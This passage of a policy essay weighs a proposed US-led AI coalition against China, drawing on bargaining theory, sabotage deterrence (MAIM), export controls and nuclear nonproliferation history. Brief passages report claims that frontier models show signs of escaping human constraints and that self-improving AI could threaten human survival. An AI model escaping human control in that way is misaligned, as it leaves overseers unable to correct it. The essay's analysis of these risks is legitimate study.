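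A nuclear war could destroy far more than half, so China would probably accept a very bad peace rather than start one. But the model leaves out racing and covert sabotage, which are much less destructive than war and can keep the coalition from pulling so far ahead. A government that shares the fear Fearon describes would presumably try those first.

Frontier AI is also awkward to concede because it is a source of power, like the Golan Heights, a plateau that gives its holder a military advantage. Giving up some of it today makes it harder to refuse the next demand. Even so, Powell reports a later result of Fearon's, that two states can keep making concessions without fighting as long as each one shifts power only slightly. The danger comes when a single concession would shift power sharply, as when the next piece of land contains a mountain pass. If AI progress is fairly smooth, China and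 the coalition could trade small steps, such as a shipment of chips for the inspection of one data centre, and either could stop if the other cheated. AI that does its own research would make such trades dangerous if it suddenly gave one side a decisive advantage.

Babic and Wong, two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, are more hopeful. They compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a trust dilemma in which hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The stag stands for mutually profitable commerce and the avoidance of mistakes such as an accidental escalation. But Fearon thinks two states should easily solve a pure stag hunt by talking. American and Chinese leaders do talk, so their failure to agree suggests that one or both sides also see something to gain from winning alone, or fear what the other would do with a lead.

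### Great powers and small ones

China would give up much more bargaining power than a small state usually would by accepting the coalition's offer. Its best means of enforcing the bargain is the threat to compete if the coalition breaks its word. It can make that threat only while it has its own frontier AI programme, which the bargain would require it to give up. Kenya, by contrast, couldn't force the United States to honour an agreement even before signing it, so it would have less to lose by signing.

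Size is only a rough guide, though. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a damaging war that both had wanted to avoid. Finland was small, but the demand threatened what ability it had to resist. The Netherlands would have a similar reason to hesitate if the coalition asked it to move its production of lithography machines to the United States. It would lose the one thing it could withhold if Washington later cut off its access to AI.

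Fearon adds that small states sometimes fight losing wars to show that they are hard to subjugate. Most states that an AI coalition would court have no comparable way to resist it, since they can neither build frontier models nor sabotage other countries' models. The coalition could recruit dozens of them without learning much about how China would respond.

### The party's own survival

The officials who would sign for China also have their own positions to protect. Amodei's plan to give Chinese citizens uncensored AI and help with organising already threatens those positions. Corr thinks that, given AI's immense power, asking autocracies for democratic reforms as well as an end to aggression would not be asking much more. A Communist Party official could see that as a demand to give up power, even if the United States promised never to attack China.

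More benefits would not necessarily solve this, because a richer China would do little for a party that no longer governed it. Powell describes a similar problem within countries, where factions may fight because neither can credibly promise to share with the other after gaining power. A future democratic government might offer party leaders immunity from prosecution, but it couldn't bind later governments. The leaders might therefore reject a deal that was good for almost everyone else in China.

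Amodei's 2026 terms don't require elections, but members must still give up AI-powered repression. A party that relies on surveillance to find its opponents early would see this as a serious risk. There are good moral reasons for the condition, but it makes the bargain much harder for Beijing to accept.

### A larger offer or a narrower one

A defender of the entente can reply that the benefits of AI could be large enough to outweigh these fears. Suppose that, in the example, the coalition's AI increases the total to be divided starting next year, and that China misses this increase if it fights now. If China can still keep 28 percent, waiting is better for it as long as the total grows by more than about a fifth. Powerful AI could plausibly produce far more growth than that.

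But 28 percent is the most that China could keep. If the coalition drove the hardest possible bargain, China would get only the 8 percent it could expect from fighting in its weakened position. The total would then have to grow more than fourfold. The model also assumes that money can replace security, but leaders who fear for their survival might not trade security for any amount of growth.

A large enough lead could also change China's decision. If the coalition already had a 90 percent chance of winning, fighting now would bring China only 0.08 a year, and almost any offer would be better. The coalition's growing advantage gives China a reason to resist, but resistance achieves very little once that advantage is complete. For Amodei's plan to work, the coalition has to get through the period before that, when China can see that it is losing ground and can still act.

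The coalition could make that period safer by narrowing its offer to security. It would stop trying to change China's government and promise not to threaten its survival. In return, China would accept limits on military uses of AI or on aggression against its neighbours. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could make such a promise believable even if AI let it overwhelm its rivals.

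They find that most ordinary signals are too weak. An aggressive government would make a gesture that required sacrifice as readily as a peaceful government would, because it has even more to gain from avoiding attack while it is still vulnerable. A public pledge would put America's reputation at stake, but a dominant United States would care less about it, and voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Intentions can also change with a new president or with the experience of having so much power. Beijing has already seen Washington announce chip export rules and abandon them within four months.

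Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow arrangement, in which the United States would hand over assets that it would get back only if it kept its promise. This does not depend on anyone's goodwill, but the assets would have to be worth more than world domination, or at least more than an aggressive president thought domination was worth. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. China would then need to verify that the models refused to help attack it, that nobody had retrained them, and that no secret model existed. Inspections that thorough would probably expose American secrets.

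Their conclusion is still fairly hopeful, because China may not be certain that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will soon have one, or that the United States would use that advantage to destroy China. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, and it would have to last only until China caught up or found another source of strength. This reasoning seems right for preventing war, but persuading China to stop competing requires much more trust, since China would then have no prospect of catching up.

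*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's ideas to superintelligence, argues that rivals would find the carrot far more attractive than risking nuclear war if the leading country could guarantee that it would share the economic gains and leave them alone. The essay suggests that better lie detection, or AI systems that refuse to disempower other nations, could provide this guarantee. Such systems would rule out part of Amodei's plan, because a model that strictly respected China's sovereignty would presumably refuse to help Chinese citizens overthrow their government.

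### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It predicts that rivals would disrupt a bid for AI dominance, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

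Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals would not wait for a state to gain sole control of superintelligence, because that state could design weapons fast enough to overpower everyone else and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then openly attack data centres if the project continued. Frontier data centres are easy targets because they are too large and hot to hide underground. Most laboratories also have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

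Knowing this, each side would avoid the most threatening projects. Hendrycks and Khoja especially want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. They cite Amodei's remark that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage as evidence that companies are planning for it. If they are right, the entente's public plan for lasting superiority gives China a reason to prepare sabotage, and allied countries that hosted the coalition's data centres would also be at risk of it.

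Detection may be the weakest part of the theory. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a breakthrough can also come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had achieved so much with relatively little computing power. A government could miss a breakthrough, or attack a new national cloud service after mistaking it for a bid to dominate the world. Research spread across a dozen companies is also hard to monitor, and the spies who monitor it could speed up their own country's programme by stealing what they find.

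Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their strategy. They think most forecasts leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Inspections and regular talks could reduce mistakes. That is a fair defence of better communication, but it doesn't show that either government could recognise when to act.

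The threat might also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that a state would lose roughly as much by halting its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue. The rival could make continuing worse by hitting other targets as well. But *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that this would replace a threat to stop the project with a threat to punish the state. A threat to punish carries a greater risk of war.

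*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better defences made cyberattacks on AI projects ineffective, a rival would have to threaten missile strikes instead. It also expects sabotage to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. To avoid provoking missile threats, Hendrycks and Khoja want states not to harden their projects too much, but a coalition that keeps security-critical AI to itself has to protect it from theft.

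Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Sabotage would mainly let China avoid accepting the coalition's terms while China was behind. The coalition could also use sabotage if China pulled ahead, so each side might be able to delay the other without persuading it of anything.

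### What denial has achieved

Export controls also slow a rival without its consent, and they carry a much lower risk of war than sabotage. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires export licences when Chinese companies use large computing clusters in overseas data centres. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips abroad that they couldn't import.

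The Chinese company Moonshot AI recently cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell processors through a data centre in Indonesia. According to The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot said the company expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely. Z.AI's delay began before the rule, when American defences against distillation grew stronger. In September, Anthropic reported intercepting nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

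The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag of three to six months behind the best American models could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. It doesn't explain how it learned of this internal estimate. If the estimate is accurate, distillation matters a good deal to DeepSeek, but ending it would still leave the American lead short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. The remote-access rule could add to that lead, but it had been in force for barely two weeks by early December, so most claims about its effects are still forecasts.

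China has responded to years of controls by investing heavily in its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a third national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two funds combined. The money hasn't closed the gap, and Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027, according to the analysis that Anthropic cites. Huawei's output could still grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

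The evidence therefore supports Amodei's claim that denial can delay Chinese developers, though so far by months rather than the few years he thinks possible. It gives no sign that China is closer to giving up. A government that expected to accept the coalition's bargain would have little reason to spend so much on replacing Nvidia. Tighter controls may even make China less willing to accept, because they increase the shift in power that is the problem in Powell's model.

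### Limits that China might accept

Some Chinese officials and party writers seem worried about where AI is heading. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

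The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is more than a message for foreign audiences. But the essay doesn't commit China to any limit, and a country can adopt domestic safety standards while still trying hard to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, suspects that China would use international limits to slow everyone else while it closed the gap. This suspicion is reasonable for any country that is behind, and it is a good reason to insist on inspections. But a government can want both to catch up and to avoid a disaster, so the suspicion doesn't show that Chinese fears of losing control are insincere.

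Those fears might make China more willing to accept limits that also bind the United States, which is very different from accepting an American lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes such an approach, based on mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats to attack each other's projects. A ban on fully automated AI research would be an obvious place to start, because it would address the danger *Qiushi* describes and prohibit the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. But it would also block the coalition's most likely way to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, so the United States would have to give up part of the entente strategy to get China's agreement.

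## What the nuclear bargain shows

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which each feared in the other's hands, and most other countries joined them. Several AI proposals draw on this history. Amodei likens his plan to Atoms for Peace, O'Keefe named Chips for Peace after it, and Belfield modelled his chip agreement on the nonproliferation treaty that followed. Ryan cites the same treaty as an argument against a coalition of democracies.

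### From a speech to an agency

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to farming, medicine and electricity generation, especially in "the power-starved areas of the world". He hoped this would also begin to shrink the stockpiles available for bombs, and pointed out that the scheme could start before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

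Eisenhower's speech is a weaker precedent for an entente than Amodei's comparison suggests. Eisenhower said that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, perhaps all of them. He added that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. He therefore wanted the Soviet Union to take part from the start. Amodei's coalition would use benefits to isolate its rival while it built military superiority, and would offer the rival a share only at the end.

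The agency became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United Nations approved it unanimously in October 1956 and it began work in 1957, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. It was meant to promote peaceful nuclear technology and discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. It worked mainly as an inspectorate and a source of technical help, and never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described in his speech.

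### What each side promised

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its text, published by UNODA under the same title, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it built a nuclear weapon later.

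Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or accept them. Article III requires those members to accept IAEA safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check whether nuclear material has gone missing from civilian use. The article also bars all members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

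In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also promise to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible, and those that can are to help others, particularly developing countries. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament.

These promises are very uneven. Inspectors can find a hidden stock of plutonium, but they can't verify that the nuclear-weapon states are negotiating disarmament in good faith, as Article VI requires, and the article sets no deadline. The treaty also doesn't require those states to accept safeguards. The non-nuclear states had to give up their weapons option on joining, while disarmament was left for later. States courted by an entente would likewise have to make their concessions first and wait for what they were promised.

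For its first 25 years, the treaty gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, because its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. They made it permanent. Any state can still leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but leaving alone is much riskier than refusing together to renew. In the repeated game described earlier, the non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to withhold support jointly, and they did so before the nuclear states had disarmed.

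### Who joined and who left

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 members of the NPT, while *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) counts 190. The difference probably reflects disagreement over whether North Korea has legally left. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and the first three have nuclear weapons. Those three, North Korea and the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed are the nine nuclear powers.

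The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states (NTI). There are nine, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But many members never wanted a bomb, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much the treaty restrained anyone.

North Korea shows how a state can use treaty membership to buy time. It joined in 1985 but did not declare its secretly built reactors to the IAEA until 1992, by which time it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors that would be less useful for making weapons. An international consortium began building the first of them in 2002, eight years after the agreement, and stopped a year later after American officials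 accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. It cheated, but the promised benefit was also very late, and each side could cite the other's conduct as a reason to stop cooperating.

Other countries gave up weapons they already had. South Africa dismantled its own and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia, and in 1994 received assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that their borders would be respected. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine twenty years later. An entente would ask China to give up a source of power for a promise of safety, and any government asked to do that can now point to Ukraine.

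### India's reactor

The best-known failure of benefit-sharing began before the treaty existed. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. Indian engineers then built a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and in May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with that plutonium.

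India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase sounded less absurd then, because some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and mines. Article V of the NPT promises non-nuclear members the benefits of such explosions, though the nuclear-weapon states would keep control of the devices. India had not joined the treaty, and its agreements with Canada and the United States did not explicitly rule out a peaceful explosion.

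Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned. A coalition that handed over model weights on the promise that they would be used only for civilian purposes could not take them back either. It would also face more disputes about what the promise covered, because a general-purpose model has so many uses.

The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) describes how the rules tightened. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked exports of the most sensitive technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or obtained stronger safeguards. A 1978 American law made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including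 those the United States had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule only in 1992, eighteen years after India's test.

In 2008 the group exempted India from that rule, largely because Washington wanted India as a partner. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. States that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade had good reason to feel cheated. An entente would risk the same resentment if it made exceptions for India.

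### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India might be an exception, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently innocent help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk.

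The agreements may partly reflect an ambition to build a bomb rather than create it, since a government that already wants one has reason to seek civilian help first. But help can also turn a vague ambition into a practical plan, and India's reactor contributed directly to its weapon.

Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* also examines why suppliers offered help. Its data on the same kind of agreements gave very little support to the idea that suppliers followed nonproliferation norms. According to a summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, suppliers wanted to strengthen allies, win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, support other democracies. Suppliers with these motives, which are close to an entente's, reward a recipient for being useful at the time of the deal. The United States helped Iran's civilian programme from 1957 until the revolution of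 1979 brought a hostile government to power. By then Iran had a research reactor and trained engineers.

Miller tested the narrower claim that a nuclear energy programme leads to weapons. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue a bomb. In countries with a working power reactor, the chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.17 percent a year, compared with 0.25 percent in countries without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was higher in countries with an energy programme (0.51 percent) than in those without (0.20 percent).

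He then ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences such as wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. None showed a clear effect in either direction, though seven suggested that energy programmes slightly reduce the risk. Countries already pursuing a bomb succeeded about as often with an energy programme (four of nine) as without one (three of eight).

These figures rest on very few events. The 0.17 percent represents a single programme, Argentina's, and the whole comparison includes only about fifteen programmes. Miller acknowledges that such rare events make an effect hard to detect. His results are good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a moderate one. In the model that includes economic and industrial capacity, an energy programme is associated with 40 percent higher odds of seeking a bomb, though that estimate could easily be due to chance. Industrial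 capacity is associated with odds about seven times as high.

The two scholars also measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, and more than twenty countries in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, including the kind that produced India's plutonium. Both could therefore be right. Training and small reactors may give a country skills with few conditions, while a large energy programme makes it depend on foreign suppliers and draws attention to its activities.

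Miller has some evidence for both restraints. In sixty declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated 14.8 percent of weapons programmes in countries with power reactors built or under construction, compared with 51.5 percent in countries without them. Countries pursuing a bomb faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had an energy programme and 8.9 percent if they did not. The declassified documents may be unrepresentative, and closer attention produced more false alarms. Analysts overestimated 48.1 percent of the programmes in countries with power reactors. A similar error rate for AI would be worrying if a rival might attack a data centre it has misunderstood.

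Sharing AI could have similarly mixed effects. Open weights and technical training resemble the help that Fuhrmann found dangerous, while supervised access to a model is more like imported reactor fuel. A large data centre with foreign chips falls between the two, because inspectors can watch it but the installed chips don't need further deliveries to keep running.

### When threats worked

Dependence took time to develop. Sweden began a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for building a bomb. Its reactors used American heavy water, and using the reactors for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose these reactors, which came with American inspections.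 Sweden had other reasons for giving up its weapons plans, but by then building a bomb would have badly damaged its energy programme.

Taiwan and South Korea started weapons programmes before their energy programmes. At a 1977 meeting on American demands, most Taiwanese officials thought Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Washington had also threatened to withdraw military protection and foreign aid, and Miller gives those threats a key role in the decisions. Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea were all friendly to the United States, so none of these cases shows that a fuel cutoff would persuade an adversary to do the same.

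Miller's earlier article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that threatened sanctions worked better than they appear to have. A government that would suffer badly from sanctions usually decides not to start a weapons programme, so nobody sanctions it. The governments that go ahead tend to be those that can withstand sanctions. Anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will therefore see mostly failures. Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, American sanctions have deterred new programmes but failed to stop existing ones. Brown University's profile of his work, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

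The timing fits his argument, though the treaty and American alliances also discouraged weapons programmes in the same years. If he is right, an entente's threats should work best on states that have not yet started building frontier AI. China already has a large programme and expects to face controls whatever it does, so the nuclear record gives little reason to think that more controls would make it stop.

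Sanctions also worked badly when they served several purposes at once. South Africa's leaders saw little to gain from giving up their bomb because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it needed the two countries for other purposes. In a later commentary, Miller (2019) advises governments to put nonproliferation ahead of their other disputes with a country and to make relief prompt and meaningful after a deal. An entente that asked China to stop its military AI, leave Taiwan alone and end AI-powered repression would go against this advice, because China could meet one demand and still face sanctions over the rest.

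### Protection from an ally

Many countries want nuclear weapons because they fear an attack. A security guarantee, in which a nuclear power promises to defend an ally, addresses that fear. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber compared countries with and without guarantees across the decades after 1945 and studied South Korea in detail. They found that countries with guarantees were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

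This result also needs some caution, because great powers choose whom to protect. They may favour countries already inclined to cooperate, but they also tend to protect countries in danger, which have more reason to want a bomb. South Korea's history supports a causal link. It began its weapons programme around the time the United States withdrew a division of troops from the country, and dropped the programme under American pressure.

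A country that guarantees an ally's security can also threaten to withdraw its military protection. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy concluded from archival evidence that such American threats were decisive in keeping West Germany from building a bomb. These threats work when the ally depends heavily on its protector and has no good substitute. West Germany met both conditions, while France doubted American protection, built its own weapons and left NATO's military command.

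Security guarantees and the threat to withdraw them therefore seem to have mattered more than technical aid in the hardest cases, where a capable state had a serious reason to want the bomb. Cheap fuel and reactors helped mainly by creating another dependence. This suggests that Amodei's offer to defend entente members against AI attacks is probably worth more to a threatened government than cheaper medicines. The offer would be worth much less if members expected to lose access to the defensive models at short notice, as European cyber defenders did in June 2026.

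### A bargain between superpowers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the more important deal behind the NPT was between the United States and the Soviet Union, rather than the one between states with and without nuclear weapons that the usual account describes. They support this with a formal model of bargaining and the history of the treaty. Both superpowers wanted to preserve their advantage over everyone else, and neither wanted the other's allies to get the bomb. Each could pressure the countries it influenced, as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Civilian benefits made it easier to bring other states in, but on this view they did not sustain the arrangement.

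Their account, unlike technical aid, explains why the treaty covered states that both superpowers could have armed. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb, and the United States had the means to prevent one. The account fits the behaviour of smaller suppliers less well. The Rising Powers Initiative, summarising a later book by Fuhrmann, lists French, Italian and Brazilian nuclear exports to Iraq between 1975 and 1981, and Soviet help to Libya after Libya had joined the treaty. Collusion between the superpowers did not stop other states from competing for sales, and sometimes did not stop the superpowers themselves.

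In the earlier model, a state joins a coalition if *pB* − *C* ≥ *O*, where *O* is the value of its best alternative. When two superpowers enforce the same rules, *O* falls for everyone, because a state that refuses one of them can't turn to the other. The superpowers can then secure cooperation with fairly modest benefits. An entente aimed at China instead gives China a strong incentive to raise *O* by offering models and training to states that stay out, so the coalition has to offer more than the nuclear powers did.

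This supports one part of Ryan's objection to a coalition of democracies, since the NPT depended on including the main rival. It gives less support to his hope for broad participation, because Washington and Moscow settled much of the treaty between themselves before others joined. The plan from Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China jointly enforce a halt, looks much more like the NPT as Coe and Vaynman describe it than Amodei's entente does.

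### Grievances of the other members

Non-nuclear states complain most about the lack of progress on disarmament. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), by the British nuclear-risk think tank BASIC, argues that the treaty's authority depends on nuclear and non-nuclear states matching each other's concessions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. All the nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces, and several, including China, are expanding them. Meanwhile, pressure to prevent proliferation falls mainly on Iran, North Korea and states that might want a nuclear option later, such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

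The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, and the nuclear powers can point to this in reply. But the two countries made those cuts mostly for their own reasons, and the cuts have stopped. More than ninety countries have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The second complaint is about technical help. Article IV asks richer members to contribute but sets no amount. IAEA members' compulsory dues fund inspections, while technical aid depends mostly on voluntary contributions, which helps explain the disappointment in the Global South that O'Keefe mentions. Many developing countries also see the export rules as an extra restriction that a club of suppliers imposed after those countries had signed the treaty. The suppliers can fairly point to research, cited by Miller,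 that links IAEA help with nuclear fuel to a higher chance of weapons programmes, but this will not do much to reassure a state that has obeyed the rules for decades.

Members have not left the treaty in large numbers over these complaints, and it benefits non-nuclear states even if the great powers break their promises. Egypt, for example, is safer if its neighbours have no bomb. An AI coalition would offer less of this protection. A state that gives up frontier AI gains some safety if nearby rivals do too, but its economy may fall further behind, and neighbours without frontier programmes might still download dangerous models.

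### The 2026 conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The meeting that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row at which they failed to agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document to the members because he knew they would not agree.

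Iran's complaint had substance. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but two nuclear-armed states then bombed facilities that inspectors were supposed to monitor. Any state asked to register its data centres will want to know whether the register could be used to choose targets for attack.

Earlier conferences also broke down over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to text about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Wan thinks blaming the sentence about Iran hides wider weaknesses in the draft.

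The changes to the text support Wan. According to the United Nations account, successive drafts dropped or weakened criticism of growing arsenals and language on the urgency of disarmament and a successor to New START. They also dropped the principle that making the treaty permanent did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs.

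Rival powers showed little of their earlier cooperation at the New York conference. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews, and that Russia pushed to delete criticism of North Korea's weapons. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, and its members still say they support it, but the conference's failure suggests that the great powers are less willing to enforce the bargain together.

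### How the entente designs compare

The three main coalition designs borrow the treaty's language more than its structure.

| Feature | NPT | Amodei's 2026 coalition | O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do rivals co-sponsor it? | Yes, the United States and the Soviet Union | No, it is directed partly against China | No, though China might join later | Probably not, but China could qualify |
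| What is withheld? | Nuclear weapons and help in making them | Chips and chipmaking equipment | High-risk models, chips and large-scale computing | Large quantities of the most advanced chips |
| Can others detect a breach? | Often at known facilities, less easily at secret ones | Large data centres are visible, copied models are not | Same as for Amodei, with possible monitoring of cloud use | Auditors can count chips but not see better algorithms |
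| Is there a right to benefits? | Yes, to peaceful technology under safeguards | None stated; members share benefits | Yes, for members, on terms they help write | Certified states can import the chips |
| What must the holders do? | Negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline | Follow safety rules and reject AI-powered repression | Regulate their own AI and fund benefits | Meet the same safety standards as buyers |
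| Who inspects? | The IAEA, mainly in non-nuclear states | Not specified | International experts and other members | An international agency and chip auditors |
| How exclusive is it? | Members may trade and ally with either bloc | Members deny chips to adversaries | Non-members lose access to frontier systems | Uncertified states cannot import the chips |
| How fast does the technology change? | Slowly; reactors last for decades | Fast; the coalition hopes to extend its lead | Fast; safety tests need frequent revision | Fast; chips go out of date within years or months |

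O'Keefe and Belfield ask more of the leading states than the NPT does in one respect, because they would apply safety rules to everyone's frontier AI. But neither asks those states to give up their lead, even eventually. Amodei's coalition comes closest to dropping Article VI, the NPT's disarmament clause, since one of the coalition's purposes is to keep an advantage over its rival.

### Where AI is harder to divide

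Nuclear technology has a physical boundary between most civilian and military uses. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons need about 90 percent. The boundary is imperfect because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, but inspectors can measure enrichment and weigh the material. They have no similar measurement to distinguish an AI model for running a factory from one for planning a war. Chips also have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium.

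A thief who steals a reactor design still needs years to build the reactor, but one who steals a model can run it as soon as they have enough chips. A coalition cannot take back knowledge or copied software, but it would lose much more at once if a model were copied. Chips are therefore the better place to apply nuclear-style controls, as Belfield proposes.

The supply of chips is easier to control than that of nuclear goods in one way, because it depends on fewer manufacturers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore enforce rules that took dozens of nuclear exporters years to agree on. That advantage may shrink. A policy brief from the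 Belfer Center warns that the decline of America's nuclear industry has weakened the country's influence over other countries' nuclear programmes, and a successful Chinese chip industry would weaken its influence over AI in the same way. Advocates of wide exports could cite this in their favour.

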